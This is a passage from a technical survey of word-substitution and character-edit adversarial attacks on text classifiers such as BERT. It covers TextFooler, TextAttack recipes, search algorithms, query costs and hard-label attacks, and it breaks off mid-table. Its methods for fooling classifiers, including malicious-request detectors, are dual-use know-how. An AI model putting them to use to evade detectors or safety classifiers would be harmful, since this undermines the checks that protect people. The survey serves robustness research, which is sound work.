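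An average MR sentence therefore needs three or four replacements, and an average IMDB review about 13. The number of queries grows roughly with the length of the text, at five to eight per word. One of these is for the ranking, and most of the rest test candidate replacements.

The older networks were easier to fool. On IMDB, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero with only 3.5% of the words changed, and the LSTM's fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Fake News was the hardest dataset to attack for all three models. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model classify a real article as fake, but much harder to do the reverse.

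These results were striking in 2019, because BERT was among the best classifiers available and few people had attacked it. BERT is small by current standards, and the figures are mostly useful as a baseline. They also depend on constraints that turned out to be looser than they first appeared.

### What the ranking contributes

To test the importance ranking, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On AG's News the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%, and on SNLI 59.2% and 4.0%.

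The choice of words clearly matters a great deal. But the random version had to stop at the same share of changed words, so the experiment does not show that an attack without a ranking would fail if it could keep going. Such an attack would eventually reach the important words after changing many others that made no difference, while the ranking lets TextFooler succeed with few changes.

Replacing randomly chosen words still lowered accuracy on SNLI by 30 points. In an eight-word sentence, a randomly chosen word has a fair chance of being important.

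### Why the similarity check does so little

Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack easier, but not by much.

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, with check | Without check | Queries, with check | Without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% | 6.2% | 166 | 131 |
| IMDB | 13.6% | 11.2% | 1,134 | 884 |
| SNLI | 4.0% | 3.6% | 60 | 57 |

The check did remove some bad replacements. TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without it and to "melrose spot" with it. It changed "expressive" to "diction" without the check and to "affective" with it, which is better but still wrong.

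One reason for the small effect is that the check compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original, so each replacement can move the text a little further from the original without failing the check. The paper describes a comparison with the source text, but its pseudocode uses the current altered text instead.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues measured how much this matters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). They attacked BERT on 1,000 AG's News items and 1,000 short Yelp reviews, first with the standard attack, then without the sentence check, and finally with a check that kept the same threshold but always compared against the original text.

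| Version of TextFooler | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence check | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Standard check, against the previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Same threshold, against the original | 24.95% | 49.22% |

The standard check blocked almost no attacks, while the corrected one blocked most of those on AG's News and nearly half of those on Yelp. With a slightly stricter sentence check in place, raising the cutoff for individual words from 0.7 to 0.8 also lowered the success rate on Yelp from 25.18% to 11.09%.

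In TextAttack's version, the check compares stretches of 15 words and skips any text shorter than that. It would have skipped the nine-word sentence in the worked example and most SNLI sentences. Jin and colleagues attribute the small effect on SNLI to the encoder being less sensitive to changes in short sentences, but if their own code also skipped short texts, the skipping is probably the simpler explanation.

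According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler's released code also makes the check stricter by mistake: it leaves out the division by π and so requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. The largest angle it allows is therefore 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.878. With the division, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees and accepted nearly every replacement. Several replacements of up to 29 degrees each can still add up to a large change.

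Checking similarity to the original text against a sensible threshold would still miss some of the worst replacements, because sentence encoders can score them as high as good ones. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) replaced words in sentences with synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the same word or random words, and tracked the encoders' similarity scores. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right one.

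### Errors in the altered texts

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in TextFooler's output, and each has its origin in a different part of the method.

The first is a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" are close in meaning when the subject is evidence, but the embeddings have a single vector for each word and don't distinguish between its senses.

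Grammatical errors are also frequent. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun or a verb, so a part-of-speech filter can't easily catch the mistake. The filter in TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so it would allow this substitution even if it tagged both words correctly.

The last kind depends on the task. For example, "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If the attack changes the first of these to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. The new sentence is fluent and close in meaning to the old one, but the correct answer has changed. A model that changes its answer to "neutral" is right, yet the attack still counts as a success. In sentiment classification, the same swap would not change the correct answer.

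Studies disagree on how common such errors are. Raters in the original study judged most of the altered texts similar in meaning to the originals, but later studies that asked about the changes directly got much less favourable answers. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts against BERT on MR, nine of which succeeded. Among the successes, "passable date film" became "presentable date film", a reasonable swap, and "clever bits" became "clever smithereens", which is odd but harmless. In a positive review, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". The attack also changed the title of the film *Possession* to "property".

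In seven of those nine cases, BERT gave its new label a probability of less than 66%, although it had usually been almost certain of the original one. This is because TextFooler stops as soon as replacing a word changes the prediction and, among the candidates that change it, picks the most similar one rather than the most damaging. Its success rates would presumably be lower if it had to meet a confidence requirement like the one in some of the HotFlip experiments.

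Words like "smithereens" also suggest why the attack works. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data. On AG's News, the median original word appeared 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19. On AG's News, 67% of the original words were also relatively more frequent in texts with the correct label than in texts with any other label, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is about what chance would give with four labels. In many cases, then, TextFooler seems to replace a familiar clue to the correct label with a word that is rare in the fine-tuning data, which exposes a real weakness in the classifier, but a narrower one than failing to understand common synonyms.

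### Use as a baseline

TextFooler is still widely used. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla classifiers, describes it as one of two standard black-box baselines for word substitution. But its results vary considerably with the kind of text. *WADBERT* (2026) tested five attacks on a model that detects malicious web requests, and TextFooler had the lowest success rate. The other four attacks took their candidates from a language model, which proposes words that fit the surrounding text. The paper attributes TextFooler's lower success rate to its use of nearest neighbours, which made less effective replacements. Web requests also contain many strings that are not English words, and embeddings built from ordinary vocabulary provide few useful replacements for them.

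## TextAttack and the sources of replacement text

HotFlip's word-level attack and TextFooler choose their changes very differently, but they have many parts in common. For example, both leave stop words alone and require a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. TextAttack, a Python library that Morris and colleagues released in 2020, implements each shared part once and builds attacks from these parts. In TextAttack, every attack has four components, and a researcher can change one and keep the other three. The source of the replacement text differs most between attacks, and each source has its own typical errors.

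### The four components

- The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. It also gives every text a score, such as how far the probability of the correct label has fallen, so that the search can compare texts that have not succeeded yet.
- The transformation takes a text and generates candidate perturbations, without regard to whether they make sense.
- The constraints decide which candidates are valid. Some apply before the transformation runs, such as a ban on changing stop words. Others compare the finished candidate with an earlier version of the text, for instance by counting edits or grammatical errors.
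- The search method chooses which texts to transform and which candidates to keep.

The attack runs as a loop. The search method passes a text to the transformation, which generates candidates. The constraints remove the invalid ones, and the goal function scores the rest. The search method then picks the next text to transform, and the loop repeats until a candidate succeeds or the search method runs out of options.

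These are TextAttack's settings for the two attacks:

| Attack | Goal function | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (words) | Any wrong label | Words with the best gradient estimates | At most 2 words changed; word similarity at least 0.8; same part of speech | Beam search, 10 texts kept |
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity at least 0.5; same part of speech; sentence similarity at least 0.84 | Greedy, most important word first |

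Both also forbid changing a stop word or changing the same word twice. TextFooler's released code sets the limit at 0.5 radians, which converts to 0.84 on the 1 − θ/π scale.

The scheme separates an attack's method from its limits. For example, a user can loosen HotFlip's two-word limit or its 0.8 cutoff without changing the gradient formula.

### Making a new attack by changing one component

A researcher can turn TextFooler into an attack on translation systems by replacing its goal function with one that requires every word of a model's output to change. The transformation, constraints and search stay the same, so the goal function is the only new code. Morris and colleagues turned PWWS, an English attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary, into a French one by substituting a French dictionary.

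Changing TextFooler's transformation gives a different attack on the same classifiers. In *BAE* (2020), Garg and Ramakrishnan hid a word and had BERT fill the gap instead of looking up the word's neighbours. TextAttack's version of BAE uses the same goal function and greedy search as TextFooler, but it drops the word-similarity constraint and sets a stricter cutoff for sentence similarity.

That last difference makes the two success rates hard to compare. Morris and colleagues advise against comparing ready-made attacks, since a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or looser constraints. A fair test of two transformations would keep the constraints and the search method the same.

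### What the library supplies

At publication, TextAttack included 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes, from earlier papers and 82 trained models to run them on. Users can also attack their own models by writing a short wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. The rest of the library accesses the model only through this wrapper. Morris and colleagues had first tried to detect each model's type automatically, but too many models were special cases.

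TextAttack stores each input as an object with both the original text and its division into words. Many earlier implementations discarded the text after tokenisation and edited the tokens. Since tokenisers often split "aren't" into pieces, an attack could replace the final "t" with "too" and produce "aren'too". A classifier might well misclassify such a text, but a synonym wouldn't be the cause. Because TextAttack keeps the original text, it can replace whole words and preserve the punctuation and capitals.

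TextAttack also caches the victim model's outputs, because some searches return to the same text many times. Morris and colleagues measured this on 100 SST sentences with BERT as the victim model. A genetic algorithm made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, of which 736 were repeats that could be read from the cache. A particle swarm search made 3,745 queries, of which 3,080 were repeats. The model therefore had to process only about 293 texts per sentence for the genetic algorithm and 665 for the particle swarm search, which are the numbers that matter to an attacker who pays for each query.

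### Recipes, releases and the main alternative

A TextAttack recipe can differ from the attack in the original paper. Its version of BERT-Attack, for example, tries 8 candidates per word by default, while the paper used 48. Its version of PWWS doesn't replace names, which would require the full labelled dataset. In the 2020 tests, a genetic algorithm with stricter language constraints than the original fooled an LSTM on 73.0% of IMDB reviews, compared with 97.0% in the original paper.

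Results can also depend on the version of TextAttack. According to its *Releases* page, version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made the library report too few queries and another that made attacks based on masked language models try the least likely words first.

TextAttack's documentation now lists 24 recipes, including some for French, Spanish and Chinese. Development seems to have paused after July 2024, the date of the last code change in an April 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026, and the developers still describe the library as "alpha".

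The main alternative to TextAttack is *OpenAttack*, a library from Tsinghua University (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020). It has 15 attacks and imposes less structure on them than TextAttack does. Six of the 15 were missing from TextAttack in 2021, including one universal attack and all three attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

### Synonyms from dictionaries

WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. Unlike ordinary embeddings, it separates opposites, so "bad" will not appear as a synonym of "good".

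PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet and ranks words by combining their importance with the damage their best replacement does. The most common problem is that a synonym fits the wrong sense of the word. In "the plot is slow", "plot" means a story, but WordNet lists "patch" as a synonym for "plot" in the sense of a piece of land. WordNet also stores words in their base form, so unless the attack restores the ending, "the jokes are stale" can become "the gag are stale". TextAttack's PWWS recipe would allow both changes, because its only constraints are bans on changing stop words and changing a word twice.

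Zang and colleagues (2020) used HowNet, a database that describes each sense of a word with a few basic units of meaning called sememes. Their attack can replace a word with any other that has the same sememes and part of speech. This gives it more candidates than a list of strict synonyms, but two words can share sememes without meaning the same thing. If the database described "apple" and "pear" only as fruit, the attack could swap them. The swap would rarely matter in a film review, but in SNLI it could change the correct answer, since "a girl eats a pear" does not follow from "a girl eats an apple".

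TextAttack's version of this attack merges the paper's three replacement lists and sets no limit on the number of candidates. It succeeded against BERT on 91.8% of SNLI pairs, compared with 78.9% in the original paper. The larger set of candidates probably explains part of the increase. TextAttack's version has no similarity check, so the 91.8% may include many pairs whose correct answer changed.

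### Words proposed by a masked language model

BERT is a masked language model, which means that its pre-training includes filling in missing words. BAE hides one word of the text and takes the 50 words to which BERT assigns the highest probability in the gap. These words usually fit the context because BERT's predictions depend on the rest of the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that a synonym list might replace "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" with "broke", while a method that uses context might choose "terrible".

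But a word that fits the gap need not mean the same as the word it replaces. Their example is "the food was good":

1. BAE hides "good" and gives BERT "the food was" followed by a gap.
2. BERT may propose "bad", which is as natural there as "good". Nothing in the remaining words shows which of the two the writer used.
3. "Bad" is an adjective like "good", so it passes the part-of-speech check.
4. The sentence-similarity check might reject it, but sentence encoders often score opposites as high as synonyms. TextAttack's recipe skips this check for texts shorter than 15 words, so here it would not run at all.
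5. The victim model changes its prediction from positive to negative, and the attack counts this as a success.

When a replacement word reverses the meaning of a text, the victim model makes no mistake by changing its prediction. The search tends to select such words because they are likely to change the prediction. If the classifier correctly labels "the food was great" and "the food was tasty" as positive, "bad" may be the only candidate to replace "great" that changes the label. The better the classifier, the larger the share of apparent successes that may come from reversed meanings.

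When the meaning survives, the results often read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", which is natural English, although "decent" is weaker praise than "great".

BAE can also insert words next to existing ones. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each version of the attack.

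| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 27.0% | 32.0% | 30.7% |
| BAE, replace | 31.0% | 46.0% | 44.1% |
| BAE, insert | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 16.0% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| BAE, replace, then insert | 12.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

When it only replaced words, BAE was less effective against BERT than TextFooler on six of the seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. They suggest this is because the classifier and the model proposing the words both started from the same pre-trained BERT, so the proposed words may not affect the classifier much. Against a word-level LSTM, BAE's replacements were more effective than TextFooler's on six of the seven datasets, which fits this explanation.

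Most of BAE's advantage therefore comes from insertion. With words inserted, one positive review became "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and BERT labelled it negative. "Platform" is odd, but "lovely" and "pleasant" only make the review more positive, so BERT's label is clearly wrong. TextAttack includes only the version of BAE that replaces words, which was the weakest of the four versions against BERT on every dataset.

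BERT-Attack, also from 2020, takes its candidates from BERT too, and can replace words that BERT splits into several pieces. TextAttack's version has very loose constraints. It can change up to 40% of the words, doesn't check parts of speech, and requires a cosine similarity of only 0.2 between the old and new sentences. This allows an angle of up to 78 degrees between their vectors, compared with 29 degrees for each of TextFooler's replacements.

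CLARE takes its proposals from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Merging is risky when one word modifies the other. Changing "barely watchable" to "watchable", for instance, would keep the sentence fluent but reverse its judgement. CLARE relies on a sentence-similarity check to catch such changes.

### Character edits without gradients

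DeepWordBug (2018) ranks words by importance and misspells the most important first. It inserts, deletes or substitutes a random character, or swaps two neighbouring ones. TextBugger, from later that year, also tries lookalike characters and, in TextAttack's version, replacing a word with one of its five nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings.

Random edits are often enough, because a word-level model can't recognize an important word after nearly any misspelling. In TextAttack's tests on MR, DeepWordBug succeeded on 86.3% of sentences against a word-level LSTM and 78.2% against BERT, which splits a misspelled word into unfamiliar pieces.

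The drawback is that readers can see the errors. DeepWordBug had to change 21.2% of the words in the MR sentences to fool BERT, or about four in a 20-word sentence. Its only limit on the total change is 30 character edits. Because it misspells each word at most once, it would normally run out of words to change in a 20-word sentence before reaching that limit.

Random edits can also produce a real word with a different meaning. Deleting one letter turns "snappy dialogue" into "sappy dialogue", which changes praise into criticism. DeepWordBug's recipe has no rule like HotFlip's against creating known words. One of TextAttack's newer recipes avoids visible changes by using lookalike letters, invisible characters and control characters that delete or reorder text.

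### Rewriting the whole sentence

Paraphrase attacks generate a new sentence that should mean the same as the original, rather than replacing words one at a time. Zeng and colleagues compared three such attacks with TextFooler on SST, using BERT as the victim model. They measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
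| SEA | Paraphrasing rules | 12% | 0.90 |
| SCPN | Paraphrases generated without consulting the victim model | 68% | 0.56 |
| GAN | New text from an encoder-decoder network | 41% | 0.26 |
| TextFooler | Word replacement | 90% | 0.87 |

SEA stayed close to the original sentences but rarely changed the prediction. The other two changed it more often, but their low similarity scores suggest that many of their sentences no longer meant the same as the originals. If so, the new prediction may often have been correct. These are older systems, and large language models can now paraphrase much more fluently.

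Zeng and colleagues argue that TextAttack's framework does not suit sentence-level attacks. Several of its constraints compare an old word with its replacement, but a paraphrase may not replace words one for one. TextAttack has since added back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, to generate extra training data. It has no recipe for a paraphrase attack.

### The same attack in two libraries

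Both libraries have published results for several of the same attacks on SST with BERT.

| Attack | Success in TextAttack | Success in OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% |
| Zang and colleagues' attack | 91.3% | 82% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% |

DeepWordBug looks stronger than BAE in one library and much weaker in the other. The two teams trained their victim models separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The implementations also clearly differ, since TextAttack's BAE changed 14.5% of the words and OpenAttack's changed 68%. A success rate for a named attack therefore means little without the library, its version and its settings.

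### One search per input

All of TextAttack's standard recipes search for a new perturbation for each text. According to the *Attack API Reference*, the function that runs an attack takes a single example, and a comment in the source code describes it as working on "one sample at a time". When the library runs on several graphics processors, each processor also attacks its own texts separately.

None of TextAttack's 24 recipes is a universal attack. A user could test a known trigger by adding it to every text and measuring the model's accuracy, but finding one would take new code, because the goal function scores one perturbed text and a search for a trigger has to score the same words on many texts at once.

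OpenAttack includes a universal attack, based on the triggers of Wallace and colleagues. In the tests on SST, it succeeded on 43% of the sentences, with 2 queries and 0.08 seconds per sentence. TextFooler succeeded on 90%, but needed an average of 130.5 queries and 5.75 seconds. The universal attack needs so few queries and so little time per sentence because it searches for its triggers beforehand.

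## Search methods and what they cost

An attacker who needs a new perturbation for every text must run a new search each time, and the effort is usually measured in queries to the model. The search method affects how many queries the attack needs, how often it succeeds and how many words it changes. Published success rates tend to exaggerate the differences between search methods, because most new methods were introduced together with new constraints.

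### The number of possible texts

If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)ᵂ − 1,

because each word can also stay as it is, and the −1 removes the original text. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, that comes to about 6.7 × 10²⁰. At a thousand queries per second, trying them all would take about 21 billion years.

The number of possible altered texts falls quickly when the constraints get stricter. If only five of the 20 words have valid substitutes, and each of those has three, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 altered texts. An attacker could try them all, and needs a clever search only when the constraints allow too many texts to try.

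### Greedy search, beam search and word ranking

With soft-label access, a search can score any altered text by how far it lowers the probability of the correct label. Greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the altered text with the best score and repeats from there. For a text of W words with T possible substitutes each, a round takes up to W × T queries and there can be W rounds, so the number of queries grows with W²T.

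Beam search, which HotFlip ran on gradient estimates, keeps the b best texts instead of one. Without gradients, it has to query the victim model about every candidate, which makes it up to b times as expensive as greedy search. The extra texts help when the best first change isn't part of the best pair. Suppose the text is "a dull and tedious film", with a probability of 0.90 for negative, and the attack has three substitutes. (The numbers are invented.)

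| Text | Probability of negative |
|---|---|
| a muted and tedious film | 0.70 |
| a dull and lengthy film | 0.75 |
| a quiet and tedious film | 0.80 |
| a muted and lengthy film | 0.55 |
| a quiet and lengthy film | 0.45 |

Greedy search picks "muted" first, then adds "lengthy", and gets stuck at 0.55. Beam search with a width of two also keeps "a dull and lengthy film", then replaces "dull" with "quiet", which changes the prediction.

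TextFooler's method, word importance ranking, avoids the repeated rounds. It needs W queries to rank the words and at most T more for each word it changes, so the number of queries grows only with WT. But the ranking can go out of date. In the example, either adjective might be enough on its own for a negative prediction, so deleting one would barely lower the score and both would rank low. Once "dull" was gone, greedy search would measure the increased importance of "tedious", but TextFooler would still use the old ranking.

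### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, introduced a search that improves 60 altered texts in parallel:

1. Make 60 copies of the original and replace one randomly chosen word in each. The candidates are the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. A language model keeps the four that best fit the context, and the attack uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
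2. Score all 60 texts by that probability. If the best one changes the prediction, stop.
3. Otherwise, carry the best text over unchanged and create 59 new ones. Each has two parents, drawn at random with a preference for high scores, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal chance.
4. Replace one more word in each new text, as in step 1, and return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

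Mixing two parents can bring together useful changes from different texts. It can also restore an original word, which TextFooler never does.

Against an LSTM, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly applying the same replacement step to a single text succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words. Keeping a population of texts clearly helps, but the single-text version chose which words to replace at random, so the experiment doesn't show that a genetic search beats one that ranks the words well.

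### Particle swarm optimisation

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduced both HowNet, the database of basic units of meaning, and a new search method to this field. The method adapts particle swarm optimisation, which imitates the way birds flock. Each of 60 "particles" is a version of the text, starting with one random replacement. The algorithm stores the best text each particle has reached and the best text reached by the whole swarm.

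In each round, a particle may copy words from its own best text and then from the overall best. At first it has an 80% chance of moving towards its own best and a 20% chance of moving towards the overall best, and these chances gradually swap, so the particles explore separately before they converge. Each word also has a velocity v, and the particle copies that word with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The velocity changes by the rule

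v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where x is the particle's current word, p and g are the words in its own best text and the overall best, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The paper defines I as 1 when the two words match and −1 when they differ. That looks like a sign error, since it makes a particle less likely to copy exactly those words that it doesn't yet have.

Finally, the particle may receive another random replacement. The chance of this shrinks as more words change and reaches zero when half differ from the original.

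With WordNet synonyms, swarm search succeeded against BERT on 80.9% of SST sentences, compared with 78.4% for the genetic algorithm and 64.6% for greedy search. Replacing WordNet with HowNet, which supplied an average of 11 substitutes per word on SST instead of three, raised the swarm's success rate to 91.2%. The larger search space therefore improved the result more than switching from genetic to swarm search did.

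### Cost in theory

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared how each method's query count grows. The last column estimates the maximum number of queries each method could make on a 20-word text with 10 substitutes per word. The figure for word ranking includes the 20 queries that produce the ranking. The greedy and beam figures are lower than W²T and 8W²T because each word can change only once, so each round has one fewer word to try. The figures for the genetic algorithm and the swarm assume 60 texts and 20 rounds.

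| Search method | Queries grow with | Rough maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | WT | 220 |
| Greedy | W²T | 2,100 |
| Beam, 8 texts kept | 8W²T | 15,400 |
| Genetic algorithm | rounds × texts × T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | rounds × texts × WT | 240,000 |

The number of queries the genetic algorithm makes doesn't depend directly on the length of the text, because it picks one word per text before testing substitutes. In this version of particle swarm optimization, each particle generates substitutes for every word before choosing one at random, which is why it needs many more queries.

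### The same search space for every method

To compare the methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues ran all of them in TextAttack with identical constraints. They took substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet. Every replacement had to keep its part of speech, and the whole text had to score at least 0.9 on a similarity measure. Words from the embeddings also needed a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the original word. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR.

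These are the results for BERT on Yelp, with no limit on queries. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Embeddings: success | Queries | HowNet: success | Queries | WordNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
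| Beam, 8 texts kept | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

In the embedding space, replacing deletion ranking with the swarm raises the success rate by 13.5 points but takes over 100 times as many queries. Keeping deletion ranking and switching to HowNet raises it by 58 points with about twice as many queries. The search space therefore matters far more than the algorithm here. But HowNet's words didn't have to pass the word-similarity test, so many of the extra successes may use words that a reader wouldn't accept as synonyms.

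Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimization's success rate was on average only 1.2 points higher than beam search's, and it made about six times as many queries, even with one extreme case left out.

Random order did worse than deletion ranking even though both could go through the whole text. One likely reason is that the similarity limit applies to the text as a whole, so an attack that changes unimportant words first may reach the limit before it gets to the important ones.

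Searches that use fewer queries also change more words. On Yelp reviews that every method successfully attacked, again with substitutes drawn from word embeddings, beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2% of the words, while a search that ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them changed 6.5%. The texts from beam search were also more fluent, as measured by a language model.

For short texts, ranking the words may not save queries. On SNLI with embedding-based substitutes, greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of the pairs with an average of 7 queries, while deletion ranking succeeded on 18.5% with 22. There were so few valid substitutes that testing all of them took fewer queries than ranking the words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word ranking for anything longer than a few sentences unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

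### When search makes no difference

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) replied to this benchmark in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, arguing that its constraints left too little to search. They had tried to improve on its results with a search that estimates gradients from the model's scores, and found almost no benefit. They then counted the available substitutes. The average word in the counter-fitted embeddings has 0.72 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the other constraints remove some of those.

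They also tested a very simple method that picks positions and substitutes at random, keeps any change that improves the score, and stops when the prediction changes or it reaches a limit. Unlike the other methods, it could change the same word more than once.

| BERT on MR | With constraints: success | Queries | Without constraints: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random choice | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
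| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |

The search methods performed about equally well under strict constraints, and almost any of them worked when there were no constraints. Even in the unconstrained case, a better search changed fewer words, which matters if the altered text should resemble the original.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is a poor test of search methods. That seems right for the embedding space but too strong for the benchmark as a whole. In the HowNet space, which they didn't test, deletion ranking succeeded against BERT on 53.6% of the MR sentences, greedy search on 78.6% and the swarm on 82.4%. The choice of algorithm matters most when there are enough substitutes to choose between but not so many that nearly any series of substitutions produces a wrong label.

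### TextFooler against the genetic algorithm

TextFooler reported a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. Morris and colleagues showed this by running both searches under the same constraints on 1,000 MR sentences, with BERT as the victim model.

| Constraints | Search | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
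| TextFooler's | TextFooler's ranking | 91.1% | 77 | 18.9% |
| TextFooler's | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 3,226 | 17.2% |
| Tightened to preserve meaning | TextFooler's ranking | 10.6% | 27 | 11.1% |
| Tightened to preserve meaning | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 4,432 | 11.0% |

The genetic algorithm was the better search in both cases, but TextFooler's search is more efficient. Under TextFooler's own constraints, its success rate was about four points lower, and it used one forty-second of the queries.

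### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker with hard-label access can't rank words by deleting them one at a time, because a single deletion rarely changes the label. Most hard-label attacks instead start by replacing random words with synonyms until the prediction changes. They then put back as many original words as they can and use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original.

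Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, focus on doing this with very few queries. LBA repeatedly picks one of the words that the starting text had changed, swaps in a random synonym and calculates whether the result is worth a query. The calculation multiplies two quantities:

- The attack estimates how much the position matters from how often changes there have appeared in successful texts so far.
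- It measures quality as a weighted sum, in which keeping more of the original words counts for 50%, similarity of meaning for 25%, grammar for 15% and fluency for 10%.

LBA compares the result with the same product for the current text, adjusts for the change in similarity, and accepts or rejects the new text partly at random. This is a form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Occasionally accepting a worse text helps the search avoid getting stuck. LBA queries the victim model only with accepted texts.

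The table shows results for BERT on MR. HLA, TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack are earlier hard-label attacks.

| Attack | 50 queries: success | Words changed | 150 queries: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (sees scores) | 13.7% | 11.4% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| HLA | 90.7% | 31.0% | 94.6% | 24.1% |
| TextHoaxer | 90.7% | 21.6% | 94.6% | 15.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7% | 25.2% | 94.6% | 14.4% |
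| LBA | 90.7% | 14.0% | 94.6% | 12.1% |

All four hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random procedure to produce the starting text. The attack succeeds once that text fools the model, and the later steps only improve the text's quality. LBA changes fewer words than the others, but the gap narrows as the budget grows.

Surprisingly, attacks with less information do much better than TextFooler, partly because TextFooler uses about 20 of its 50 queries to rank the words of an average MR sentence. It also checks sentence similarity at every step, whereas the random starting procedure checks only parts of speech. When ten volunteers labelled some of LBA's altered MR sentences, made with 100 queries each, they agreed with the original label only 70.4% of the time. People disagree about some unaltered reviews too, but in a good part of that 90.7%, the sentiment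 had probably become unclear or changed.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the prediction from changing. To test a set, the attack keeps those words, masks others at random and checks whether the label stays the same. One label reveals little, so the attack repeats this many times and uses the share of trials in which the label survives in place of the missing scores. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" wasn't enough to fix the prediction, but keeping "great" and "character" was, so the attack targeted those two words.

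Each trial uses a query, so the attack treats the choice of trials as a multi-armed bandit problem. It uses most of its queries on the sets whose ranking is still uncertain, and stops early on texts whose label rarely changes under random masking. With a budget of 100 queries, it outperformed earlier hard-label attacks, including ones that begin with a heavily altered text.

### Combining several attacks

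Different searches tend to succeed on different texts, so an attacker can run several in turn. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, used BERT and 100 MR sentences to search for the best sequence of three attacks from a set of seven hard-label attacks. They chose HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, and used that sequence unchanged on other models and datasets. Each attack restarts from the original text with what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries.

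The rules were much stricter than LBA's. An attack could change at most 10% of the words, and the altered text needed a similarity of at least 0.9. The table compares the sequence with the best single attack in each case.

| Victim and dataset | OASIS | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|
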